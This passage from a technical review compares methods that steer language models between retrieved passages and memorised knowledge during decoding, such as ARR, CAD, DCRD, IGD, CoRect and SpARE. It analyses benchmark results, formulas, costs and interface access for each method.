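At 85%, greedy decoding would answer Lyon, but ARR restores Paris by a narrow margin. At 95%, the gate flips and ARR makes the false answer almost certain. A clearly written false passage can defeat the gate because the gate measures how sure the model is after reading the passage, not whether the passage is true. Such passages are easy to write, since Fouilhé and colleagues found that a coherent paragraph sways models more than a bare sentence does. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ARR's single number does not account for the reliability of the source.

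ARR raised resistance scores to between 15.75 and 33.25, while no other contrastive method in the comparison scored above 3.25. Any decoder that shifts its output back toward the prior would produce some of this gain, so a fixed τ of 0.75 is a useful comparison. The fixed setting's correction and resistance scores below are rounded.

| Model | Correction, τ = 0.75 | Correction, ARR | Resistance, τ = 0.75 | Resistance, ARR | Agreement, τ = 0.75 | Agreement, ARR |
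|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71 | 75.0 | 18 | 33.25 | 81.8 | 76.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 88.0 | 16 | 22.5 | 80.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73 | 85.75 | 4 | 15.75 | 87.0 | 88.25 |

ARR beats the fixed setting on both correction and resistance with all three models, so the gate contributes. With a constant strength of 0.5, ARR did nearly as well as the full method on Qwen2.5-7B (59.9 against 63.3, averaged over the three situations), which suggests that choosing the direction matters more than adjusting the strength. Jiang and colleagues also tested other signals for choosing the direction, and checking only whether the two runs preferred different tokens was barely better than chance.

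The gate still fails on most false passages. Judging by the no-passage scores, ARR recovers between a fifth and a third of the right answers that the passage displaced in these three models. ARR can also lower scores when the passage is right. On correction, it scored 2 to 4 points below greedy decoding for every model except Llama3-8B, although the paper reports no sacrifice there. On Natural Questions with unaltered passages, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.4% to 48.4%, but it raised the model's TriviaQA score by almost 6 points.

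### Passages that do not address the question

An irrelevant passage can cause harm without contradicting anything. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives Paris 95% and Marseille 1%. A search step then adds an article about Marseille's football club, which changes the probabilities to 85% and 12%. Greedy decoding still produces Paris. Under CAD with α = 1, Paris scores 0.85² / 0.95 = 0.76 and Marseille scores 0.12² / 0.01 = 1.44, so the answer changes to Marseille. CAD amplifies any rise in probability, even if the passage only mentioned the word. ARR would keep Paris because the article made the model less confident.

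Yu and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant passages by adding random documents to those retrieved for PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. When half the material was irrelevant, Llama3-8B lost 12.8 points with ordinary decoding, 14.1 with CAD and 5.7 with FIDES. As with false passages, most of CAD's loss also occurred with ordinary decoding, which uses no contrast.

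FIDES's advantage more likely came from moderate contrast helping the model use the relevant documents that remained than from the decoder falling back on the model's memory. The FIDES paper attributes the advantage to this fallback, which it says happens because irrelevant text triggers weaker conflict signals. But the formula doesn't allow it, because FIDES never sets its contrast strength below 0.1 and so always pushes at least slightly away from the prior.

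None of these decoders directly checks whether a passage is relevant. *CC-VQA* (2026), which concerns questions about images, criticises AdaCAD, CoCoA and similar methods for this. Its method scores how closely each retrieved sentence relates to the question, compresses the less relevant ones, and uses the scores to adjust decoding.

Lou and colleagues tested steering toward the passage on CRAG, where retrieved passages can be outdated, noisy or only partly relevant, and their four models gained 1.1 to 2.5 points on average. Steering could still have made an irrelevant passage more influential on some questions.

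### Predicting conflict from attention

In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) state that CAD scores 8.1 points below greedy decoding on average when there is little conflict. Their detailed results show a larger average loss, about 20 points, on the three datasets with unaltered passages (Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA). The 8.1 figure matches an average over all six of their datasets, including those with false passages, in which a 1.3-point gain for Llama-2-7B is counted as a loss.

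The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. On the conflict-free half of ConflictKG, the researchers' own test set, CAD lost 13.6 points on average. Nearly all of that came from Mistral-7B, which fell from 75.9% to 22.9%, while the two Llama-2 models improved slightly.

Their decoder, DCRD, first predicts whether an input involves a conflict. If not, it uses greedy decoding. If so, it uses contrastive decoding with an adjustable strength. The prediction comes from attention, on the assumption that a model is more likely to be in conflict with the passage when it pays the passage little attention. For each attention head, DCRD computes

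$$S = \frac{a_{\text{out}}}{a_{\text{ctx}} + a_{\text{out}}}$$

where $a_{\text{ctx}}$ is the average attention to the passage and $a_{\text{out}}$ the average attention to the text the model has already generated. A small trained classifier turns the scores from all heads into a yes-or-no prediction, which was right 84.7% of the time with Llama-2-7B. A classifier that used one layer's hidden state instead was right 73% to 77% of the time.

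The strength of the contrast is $\alpha/(1+\lambda\bar{S})$, where $\bar{S}$ is the average score. With the published settings of 1 for α and λ, it can vary only between 0.5 and 1. It also appears to vary in the wrong direction, because the paper reduces the contrast when the score is high, treating this as a sign of faithfulness to the passage, but by its own formula the score rises when the model attends less to the passage. This apparent reversal affects only the strength of the contrast, since the classifier can learn the relationship in either direction.

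DCRD scored 81.1% on ConflictKG with Llama-2-7B, compared with 77.5% for CAD and 66.0% for greedy decoding. Perfect conflict detection would have given only about 76%, because DCRD's contrastive decoder scored 73.9% on the conflict items when it was used for every item, and greedy decoding scored 78.1% on the rest. On conflict-free items, DCRD beat greedy decoding by 9.2 points, which is possible only if the classifier sent some of them to the contrastive decoder. The classifier may have learned to recognise when greedy decoding is about to fail, whether or not there is a conflict. That could be more useful than detecting conflict, but Zhou and colleagues don't give this explanation.

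DCRD's classifier transfers imperfectly between datasets. Training it on NQ-Swap instead lowered DCRD's score on ConflictKG to 76.9%, slightly below that of CAD, which needs no training.

### Steering when there is no conflict

A fixed steering vector acts on every question, including those that need no correction. Lou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with a vector that steers it toward the passage, but supplied no passage. The model then failed on between 8.3% and 14.5% of the questions it answered correctly without steering.

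Because of these losses, constant steering helps overall only if conflicts are common enough. If steering gains $G$ points when there is a conflict and loses $L$ points when there is none, conflicts must make up more than $L/(G+L)$ of the inputs. The table applies this formula to the vector derived from NQ-Swap.

| Test set | Accuracy without conflict | Gain in passage answers with conflict | Share of conflicts needed |
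|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap | 91.1% | 23.3 points | 28% |
| ParaConflict | 85.5% | 9.4 points | 61% |
| MacNoise | 86.7% | 7.1 points | 65% |
| CounterFact | 91.7% | 0.7 points | 92% |

The calculation favours steering because it treats the passage as right in every conflict. But it may overstate the harm steering does, because a passage that confirmed the answer would probably protect it better than no passage. Even so, most questions in an ordinary retrieval system probably don't involve a conflict, so steering on every question could easily do more harm than good.

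Reversing the sign of the same direction can help a model resist a false passage. On NQ-Swap, steering toward the prior raised Llama's share of memorised answers from 33.7% to 56.8%. When Lou and colleagues increased the contextual evidence eightfold, the share was 17.1% without steering and 47.9% with it. The vector contains no information about which sign a given question needs.

### Gates inside the network

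SHIFT, a method from June 2026, learns when to intervene from the hidden states themselves. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift*, add a gate to the feed-forward module of every layer. The gate multiplies the module's output by

$$g = 2\,\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the current hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value of $g$ below 1 weakens the module and a value above 1 strengthens it. All gates start at exactly 1, so the model initially behaves as usual. Because $g$ depends on the hidden state, it can differ for every layer, token and prompt. ParamMute, by contrast, scales down a fixed selection of layers.

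Training changes only the gates, which have about 147,500 parameters for Qwen3-8B, or 0.0018% of the model. The gated model writes several answers to each training question, and training adjusts the gates to make the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward favours answers that have the right format and match the reference answer. Nobody labels the conflicts or decides which layers store the prior.

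To see what the gates had learned, the researchers compared gate values between cases where the passage was wrong and the prior right and cases where the passage was right and the prior wrong. The values separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.832, meaning that a score based on them would rank a random case of one kind above a random case of the other 83% of the time. The untrained gates had an AUC of 0.5 because they all equal 1.

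A later version of the paper, which renames the method SPARK, shows that the method needs this dependence on the input. On three question sets with Qwen3-1.7B, the full method raised average F1 by about 9 points over ordinary decoding, while gates with a fixed value per layer raised it by only 0.2. With Qwen3-8B, the full method gained 0.9 points and the fixed gates almost nothing. Some of the smaller model's improvement comes from better-formatted answers, since training with the format reward alone gained about 5 points. The method did little harm to general ability, lowering Qwen3-1.7B's MMLU score by 1.2 points, compared with 5.1 for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

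Most of the units that respond differently to the two kinds of conflict were in the later layers, and the gates changed most in the layers with the most of these units. This is evidence that the hidden states carry some information about which source to trust. Part of this pattern may come from how researchers make false passages, because swapping a name can leave the surrounding text slightly odd. A false passage written carefully from scratch might not have such traces.

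### Asking what the user wants

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, August 2026) presents Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), which makes the user's intention part of the decoder. IGD has two modes. In STRICT mode, the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage. In TRUTH mode, the prompt warns that the passage may be misleading and asks for the correct answer.

IGD uses the original prompt, a prompt that tells the model to follow the most relevant snippet of the passage, and three differently worded prompts without the passage. It first obtains short answers from the snippet and from memory. If they differ, it outputs the memorised answer immediately, provided that

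- the answers to the three memory prompts mostly agree;
- the memory prompts make the memorised answer at least three times as likely as the snippet's answer, after adjusting for length;
- the original prompt doesn't favour the snippet's answer.

The last condition protects STRICT mode, where the instruction normally makes the snippet's answer more likely.

In all other cases, IGD adjusts each token's probability:

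$$p(t) \propto p_{\text{user}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{snippet}}(t)}{p_{\text{memory}}(t)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive λ pushes toward the passage and a negative one toward memory. If the snippet and memory runs nearly agree, λ is zero, and it grows with the divergence between them. Its sign depends on the mode and on how concentrated each run's probabilities are:

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{d}{1-d}\cdot\frac{r_{\text{snippet}}}{r_{\text{memory}}}, \qquad \lambda \propto 2\pi - 1$$

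Here $r$ is a confidence score between 0 and 1, and $d$ is 0.9 in STRICT mode and 0.3 in TRUTH mode. At equal confidence, the factor $2\pi-1$ is 0.8 in STRICT mode and −0.4 in TRUTH mode. IGD also weakens the push if the snippet gives its answer little support or the memorised answers are inconsistent.

In TRUTH mode, IGD pushes toward the passage only if the snippet run is more than 2.3 times as confident as the memory run. If the memory run gives Paris 90% and Lyon 10%, its confidence is about 0.88. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so no passage could make IGD push toward it. IGD is therefore less likely than ARR to follow a false passage, but it would be just as unlikely to follow a true one.

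The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B on three sets with supporting passages and three with false ones. For false passages, the correct response is the passage's answer in STRICT mode and the true answer in TRUTH mode.

| Decoder | STRICT, supporting | STRICT, false | TRUTH, supporting | TRUTH, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 85.9 | 82.5 | 86.2 | 30.0 |
| IGD | 86.2 | 90.1 | 81.4 | 73.7 |
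| IGD without the mode setting | 86.6 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 63.1 |
| IGD with one memory prompt | 86.1 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 54.5 |

The warning in the TRUTH prompt was not enough by itself. It left the model to judge which source to use, and with ordinary decoding the model gave the true answer only 30% of the time. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, a simpler instruction telling three commercial models to use their own knowledge made them ignore the passage about 90% of the time.

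IGD protects against false passages but lowers scores on supporting ones by about 5 points. Across the five models (7 to 32 billion parameters), the loss on individual sets in TRUTH mode ranged from 0.6 to 7.2 points. A stronger push or a lower value of $d$ recovered more true answers but increased this loss. IGD also can't restore facts that a model doesn't know. On the false passages in TRUTH mode, it reduced the share of responses repeating the passage's false answer from 57.9% to 22.5%, but 19.2% of responses still gave neither that answer nor the true one.

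### What a gate has to know

A gate has to determine whether the sources conflict, which is reliable, and what the user wants. The four methods get this information from different places.

| Method | Is there a conflict? | Which source is reliable? | What does the user want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARR | Divergence between two runs | The more confident run | Assumes truth |
| DCRD | Attention to the passage | Assumes the passage | Assumes faithfulness |
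| SHIFT | Hidden states, through learned gates | Hidden states, through learned gates | Fixed by the training reward |
| IGD | Divergence between snippet and memory | Confidence, consistency and support in the snippet | STRICT or TRUTH mode |

Detecting a conflict is the easiest part, since comparing two runs reveals it. Judging whether the passage is reliable is harder, because the same probabilities can call for opposite answers. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to Paris as the capital of France and to Argentina as world champions, but one passage gives the capital as Lyon and another reports that Spain have won the title. If the passages change its predictions by equal amounts, ARR and the token-level rule in IGD will treat the two questions identically, although the model should keep its prior about the capital and abandon its prior about the champions. A decoder could distinguish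 the two cases if it also had the passage's date and publisher, and information about whether independent sources agreed with it and whether the fact was likely to have changed since training.

Even if we know which source is right, the correct answer depends on what the user wants. Given the Lyon passage, a user checking a fact should get Paris, while a user checking what the passage claims should get Lyon. IGD's experiments specified the mode with each prompt, but a deployed system would often have to infer it from a question that fits either purpose.

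## Which approach does better in direct comparisons?

A gate determines when to intervene and in which direction, but the intervention can change either the logits or the hidden states. The closest test of that choice is an ablation in the CoRect paper, where Ma and colleagues used the same token-selection step in two ways. In one version, the decoder emitted the selected token. In the other, the token set the direction of CoRect's patches to the hidden states, and the model then generated its own output. Patching the hidden states was more accurate on every model in their chart.

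### Forcing a token or pushing toward it

In three published examples, the forced version failed and the patched version answered correctly. The forced version wrote "Ciff Richard" when asked who sang "Suddenly" with Olivia Newton-John, and "liba Gaga" when asked for the Super Bowl performer. It also gave "Lance Green" as the winner of a cooking contest, although the winner in the passage was Amber Brauner.

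In each case the selection step had picked a wrong token, since a decoder that emitted the right token every time could not have misspelled "Cliff". The test therefore mixes errors in choosing the token with the effect of forcing it. Let $s$ be the chance that the selected token is right. Let $a$ be the chance that the patched model produces the right token when the selection is right, and $b$ the chance that it does so when the selection is wrong. The accuracies at each step are

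$$\text{forced: } s \qquad\qquad \text{patched: } s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

If $s$ is 0.9, $a$ is 0.98 and $b$ is 0.5, forcing is right 90% of the time and patching 93%. For a five-token answer with independent errors, forcing gets the whole answer right 59% of the time and patching 70%. With perfect selection, forcing would always be right and patching could at best equal it. The ablation shows that a model should be free to reject an unreliable suggestion, but it does not establish where the suggestion should enter.

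The two versions also differ in strength, since forcing is the limit of CoRect's push as its multiplier grows. A cleaner test would add a moderate bonus to the selected token's logit, equal to the total increase that CoRect's approximation predicts from the patches. If patching still did better, the advantage would have to come from effects the approximation leaves out, such as the response of later layers or the altered states that later tokens attend to. Ma and colleagues report no such test.

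### CoRect against contrastive decoding

Ma and colleagues also compared CoRect with three contrastive methods on six question sets. The table gives average exact match in percent.

| Model | Greedy | CAD | COIECD | AdaCAD | CoRect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.89 | 67.84 | 69.06 | 67.27 | 72.95 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 63.08 | 66.62 | 64.17 | 64.14 | 68.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.28 | 51.53 | 49.35 | 50.75 | 59.03 |
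| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 40.06 | 50.80 | 44.01 | 42.46 | 53.51 |

CoRect had the best score in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. One exception was NQ-Swap with LLaMA3-8B, where CAD scored 80.10% and CoRect 79.32%.

CoRect does better than CAD mainly when the passage is genuine, because it lowers scores less or raises them more. Averaged over the four models, it beat CAD by 4.8 points on the five sets with genuine passages. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, for example, CAD lowered the score from 46.3% to 33.5%, while CoRect raised it to 56.3%. On NQ-Swap, the only set with false passages, CoRect's average lead was 1.6 points, so it is only slightly better than CAD at making a model answer from a false passage.

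Results on summarization show a similar pattern. Ma and colleagues used AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports a summary's claims. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, LLaMA-3-8B scored 83.30 with CoRect, 77.65 with greedy decoding and 67.00 with CAD. CoRect's lead was much smaller over the adaptive contrastive methods, AdaCAD (82.02) and COIECD (81.06). It led AdaCAD by far more on TofuEval, which asks for summaries of dialogues on a given topic, scoring 69.45 to AdaCAD's 57.11.

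Ma and colleagues conclude that internal corrections work better than corrections at the output, but the contrastive methods in their comparison were weaker than they could have been. CoRect's settings varied by type of task and were based on sensitivity tests on Natural Questions and XSum, which also appear in the results. The contrastive methods kept their published settings, including $\alpha = 1$ for CAD on all the question sets. A lower value can make a large difference. On the agreement set of Jiang and colleagues, Mistral-7B did well with $\alpha = 0.25$, but its performance collapsed with $\alpha = 1$.

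CoRect and CAD differ in which tokens they adjust, as well as in the level at which they act. CoRect promotes a single token that usually occurs in the passage, while CAD rescales the whole vocabulary and can promote filler. A decoding method could use CoRect's selection step without changing the hidden states.

### ContextFocus, COIECD and a better prompt

Anand and colleagues compared their steering vector with COIECD on ConFiQA, first with an ordinary prompt and then with the stronger prompt that presents the passage as someone's opinion. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the passage's answer, for single-fact questions and for chained questions in which every fact is false.

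| Model and prompt | Single fact: none | COIECD | ContextFocus | Chained: none | COIECD | ContextFocus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 35.3 | 35.5 | 70.9 | 12.5 | 14.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stronger | 70.4 | 69.7 | 77.5 | 30.0 | 36.6 | 48.6 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 58.9 | 62.1 | 67.8 | 19.7 | 25.9 | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B, stronger | 66.3 | 71.0 | 75.1 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 50.6 |

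ContextFocus beat COIECD in every row, but the size of its lead depended partly on the prompt. On single-fact questions, the stronger prompt helped Llama as much as the vector did, and it cut the vector's lead over COIECD from 35 points to 8. On the chained questions, the vector helped Llama much more than the prompt did, but it helped Mistral slightly less.

The paper describes steering and prompting as complementary, which was true for Mistral and Llama-3.1-70B but not always for the smaller Llama. Combining the stronger prompt with the steering vector lowered that model's score on chained questions from 53.3% to 48.6%. The share of memorised answers stayed at about 10%, so more responses contained neither answer, as happens when steering alone is too strong. A steering multiplier that suits one prompt may be too large for a stronger one.

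### SpARE and older methods

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025) compared SpARE, which edits sparse-autoencoder features, more directly with CAD in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. They tested SpARE alongside two contrastive decoders and several older ways of editing hidden states. They gave every model three worked examples to set the answer format and tuned the methods on a development set. These are exact-match scores for the answer given in the passage.

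| Method | Acts on | NQ-Swap, Llama3-8B | NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B | MacNoise, Llama3-8B | MacNoise, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.7 | 46.0 | 69.4 | 59.3 |
| DoLa | Logits | 44.3 | 15.9 | 68.5 | 23.3 |
| CAD | Logits | 65.7 | 63.1 | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| Task vector | Hidden states | 41.9 | 45.5 | 88.5 | 59.3 |
| ActAdd | Hidden states | 51.9 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| SEA, non-linear | Hidden states | 57.1 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 61.5 |
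| SpARE | Hidden states | 77.7 | 73.8 | 92.2 | 88.0 |
| Different examples | Prompt | 73.4 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 47.2 |

SpARE beat CAD by 11 to 24 points in these columns, but CAD beat all the older internal methods on NQ-Swap. DoLa and CAD both act at the output, yet DoLa, which contrasts late layers with earlier ones instead of comparing prompts, scored 47 points lower on Gemma. The level at which a method acts was therefore a poor predictor of its score.

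The last row replaces the neutral worked examples with ones in which the answer follows a false passage. These did better than CAD on NQ-Swap but worse than no intervention on MacNoise. They require no extra computation per token beyond the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also tested SpARE's two operations separately. When they only removed the features linked to the unwanted source, the models gave neither the passage's answer nor the memorised one in any test case. When they only added the features linked to the wanted source, the results were worse than with no intervention. The later key-path method worked best when it only added features, but it chose different features, so neither result holds for sparse autoencoders in general.

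### Borrowing a contrast from smaller models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, tested contrastive decoding on two models with about 70 billion, and added a method of their own called CSKS. They fine-tune one small model to follow passages and another to ignore them. At each step all three models read the same prompt, and the software computes

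$$z = z_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{follow}} - z_{\text{ignore}})$$

CSKS acts only on the large model's output. A negative $\alpha$ pushes toward the prior.

Each test question offered two options, the false answer given in the passage and the answer the model had memorised. The score counts how often the model chose the passage's answer, with more weight for questions that had absurd substitutions, paragraph-length passages or well-known subjects. On questions based on the MuSiQue dataset, the scores out of 100 were as follows.

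| Model | None | COIECD | CAD | Prompt | CSKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 38.1 | 38.4 | 37.0 | 53.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 42.6 | 43.2 | 67.7 | 52.3 | 89.3 |

CAD helped Qwen by 25 points and slightly hurt Llama. Wang and colleagues argue that large models are so strongly biased toward their priors that comparing such a model with itself, with and without the passage, gives too weak a signal. In log-odds, CAD multiplies the evidence the model takes from the passage. If the prior favours Paris by 2 and the passage shifts the odds by only 0.2, CAD with $\alpha = 1$ raises the log-odds of the passage's answer from −1.8 to −1.6, so the model still answers Paris. The small models in CSKS can supply evidence that the large one failed to extract. That explanation fits Llama but not Qwen, which improved when CAD compared it with itself.

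COIECD changed neither model's score by more than a point, probably because it leaves most confident predictions unchanged. This makes it a weak representative of contrastive decoding, so ContextFocus's large lead over COIECD may be little evidence of how ContextFocus would compare with CAD.

CSKS also lowered Qwen's score on a selection of MMLU exam questions, from 86.5% to 85.2% with $\alpha = 1$ and to 83.1% with $\alpha = 2$.

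### Nine methods in one table

Lou and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing their knowledge selection direction against eight other methods on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the eight, CSKS and CK-PLUG, act on the logits. CK-PLUG is a 2025 decoding method that shares its lead author with ConFiQA. The table averages the published scores over the four models. Each figure is the percentage of responses that contained the intended source's answer and not the other source's answer.

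| Method | Acts on | To passage, NQ-Swap | To passage, MacNoise | To prior, NQ-Swap | To prior, MacNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.1 | 24.7 | 38.8 | 48.2 |
| PH3 | Attention heads | 51.8 | 28.9 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| ContextFocus | Hidden states | 52.1 | 28.4 | 46.7 | 52.1 |
| Context-sensitivity subspace | Hidden states | 53.4 | 29.7 | 53.8 | 56.1 |
| CSKS | Logits | 56.7 | 31.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
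| CK-PLUG | Logits | 57.7 | 32.1 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| JuICE | Attention heads | 57.0 | 34.3 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| SpARE | Hidden states | 57.8 | 34.2 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| Knowledge selection direction | Hidden states | 59.3 | 34.9 | 62.8 | 62.6 |

Both output-level methods beat PH3, ContextFocus and the context-sensitivity subspace in all four columns. They also beat IRCAN, which reweights individual feed-forward units, in both tests of pushing toward the prior, but the paper's results for IRCAN in the other direction are incomplete. On NQ-Swap, CK-PLUG came within 2 points of the best internal method when pushing toward the passage. ContextFocus and the knowledge selection direction, which both add a fixed vector to one layer, were 7 points apart. The vector, layer and token position evidently matter more than whether a method changes logits or hidden states.

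The published table contains errors. It bolds the new method's 55.5% as the best score for pushing Llama toward the passage on NQ-Swap, but CSKS scored 57.2% and ContextFocus 56.8%. It also credits CK-PLUG to the SpARE paper and swaps the citations for PH3 and JuICE, so the rows for those two may also be swapped. Small gaps mean little in any case, because the scores of random control vectors varied by about 2 points between seeds on NQ-Swap.

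The gains also differ greatly from those in the methods' original papers. On NQ-Swap, ContextFocus improved Llama-3.1-8B by 20 points in Anand and colleagues' test but by 7 in Lou and colleagues'. SpARE gained 35 points with Llama3-8B in its own paper but 3 with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in Lou and colleagues' test. Lou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers the model reliably knew, which makes the priors harder to displace, and they used different prompts and scoring. In most of these papers, the new method also ranks first on average. Researchers naturally tune their own method more carefully than older ones, so an independent comparison would be more informative than another such result.

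Lou and colleagues then ran some of the methods on seven harder tests, covering retrieved documents, long conversations and instructions. CK-PLUG beat JuICE in all 28 combinations of model and test. It beat ContextFocus in 25, tied in two and lost in one. The knowledge selection direction beat CK-PLUG in 25, though CK-PLUG did better with Llama and Qwen on LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations. JuICE scored below the unmodified model in 23 of the 28, despite its strong results on short factual conflicts. Some of the heads it selects may serve other functions that these tests require.

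### Why CAD helps in one paper and fails in another

CAD is the most common baseline in these comparisons, and its results vary widely. Ma et al. and Jiang et al. both ran it on the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B with $\alpha = 1$ and reported exact match. Both used unaltered passages and drew questions from the same four datasets, although their samples were not identical.

| Questions | Ma: greedy | Ma: CAD | Jiang: greedy | Jiang: CAD |
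|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.7 | 68.2 | 31.1 | 21.2 |
| HotpotQA | 39.5 | 36.4 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 80.3 | 81.2 | 37.0 | 8.9 |
| TabMWP | 47.4 | 48.9 | 14.2 | 3.4 |

CAD hurts performance only slightly in the first study but severely in the second. The greedy scores, which involve no contrast, already differ between the studies by a factor of two or more, so the prompts or the scoring must differ.

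With greedy decoding, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9% on Natural Questions in Jiang and colleagues' study, compared with 69.5% in Ma and colleagues' study. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model answered every question in a full sentence, which their exact-match test rejects. CAD raised the score to 4.6%, presumably because it made a few answers short enough to pass. Because these low scores measure the form of the answer, they give almost no information about which source the model used.

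Strict scoring does not explain all of CAD's losses. In Jiang and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, CAD also cut Llama3's F1 from 47.5 to 18.8, even though F1 gives credit for a right answer inside a longer one. But extra words lower F1, and strong contrast makes Llama3 ramble. To distinguish wrong answers from rambling ones, a study would have to check separately whether the right name appears and whether the model gives it as the answer.

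Instruction tuning has no consistent effect on how much CAD lowers scores. On TriState-Bench, averaged over its three situations, CAD lowered the score of the base version of Mistral-7B by 28 points and that of the instruction-tuned version by 10. For Llama2-13B, the base version lost 14 points and the instruction-tuned version lost 25.

The form of the task matters more. Zhao and colleagues gave the models worked examples of short answers, and CAD then improved Llama3-8B on NQ-Swap by 23 points. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model only had to pick one of two options, so its answer could not run on, and CAD gave Qwen2.5-72B one of its largest gains anywhere. Both tests also used false passages and counted answers that followed them as correct. CAD looks best when the prior opposes the passage, the prompt fixes the format and the answer is short, and worst when the passage only confirms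 what the model already knows and the prompt doesn't specify where the answer should end.

### Cost

Anand and colleagues measured decoding time on ConFiQA. For Llama-3.1-8B, an average answer took 1.91 seconds without intervention, 5.00 with COIECD and 1.25 with ContextFocus steering. The steered answers took less time because they were half as long. Steering raised the time per token from 61 to 80 milliseconds, and COIECD raised it to 139. For Mistral-7B, whose answers hardly changed in length, the time per token was 43 milliseconds without intervention, 47 with ContextFocus and 153 with COIECD.

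Hidden-state intervention does not always take less computation than constrained decoding. CoRect cannot choose its token until a full run reaches the last layer, and it must then correct earlier layers. That seems to require a third run in addition to the two it compares. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the delay and suggest reusing stored computations to reduce it. JuICE also runs the model twice.

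| Method | Model runs | Preparation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced or banned token | One | Someone must know which token | Control of token choice |
| CAD | Two | None, apart from choosing $\alpha$ | All logits |
| CSKS | One large, two small | Fine-tuning two small models on 7,568 examples each | Logits, at least for the top tokens |
| CoRect | Apparently three | None, apart from settings for each type of task | Hidden states and attention |
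| ContextFocus | One | 1,501 questions with false passages, and 200 more to choose the layer | Hidden states at one layer |
| Knowledge selection direction | One | Questions the model reliably knows, with false passages | Hidden states at one layer |
| SpARE | One | Sparse autoencoders and examples of both behaviours | Hidden states at several layers |
| JuICE | Two | Four examples to select heads | Outputs of attention heads |

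The methods with one run per token require setup before use. This suits a system that answers many similar questions with one model, because the work of making a vector soon becomes negligible. For occasional use, or when the model changes often, CAD's doubled computation may be less of a burden. SpARE is the hardest to set up from scratch. Zhao and colleagues found public sparse autoencoders for two of their models but had to train their own for Llama-2-7B. CSKS needs less setup if its proxies are small, and proxies with 3 billion parameters steered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen about as well as proxies with 7 billion.

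### Access

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can use all of these methods on it. For a hosted model, the choice depends on what the provider's interface exposes, because hidden-state methods need the network's internals and contrastive methods need logits.

Partial access to a model's output probabilities can be enough for some tasks. In 2025, Wang and colleagues applied CSKS to GPT-3.5-Turbo by reweighting only the five most likely tokens, for which the interface provided log-probabilities. The model's score on MuSiQue rose from 51.2 to 76.3 with $\alpha = 1$ and to 93.5 with $\alpha = 2$. This approach suits two-option questions because both options will usually be among the top five tokens. In a free answer, the passage's answer might rank sixth and so could not be reweighted, and the software might have to send a new request for every token.

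Interfaces differ in how many log-probabilities they return and whether they let users adjust token scores, and providers can change both. If a service returns only text, users can change only the prompt. On single-fact questions, rewording the prompt doubled the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer, and on Llama-3-70B a prompt did better than either CAD or COIECD.
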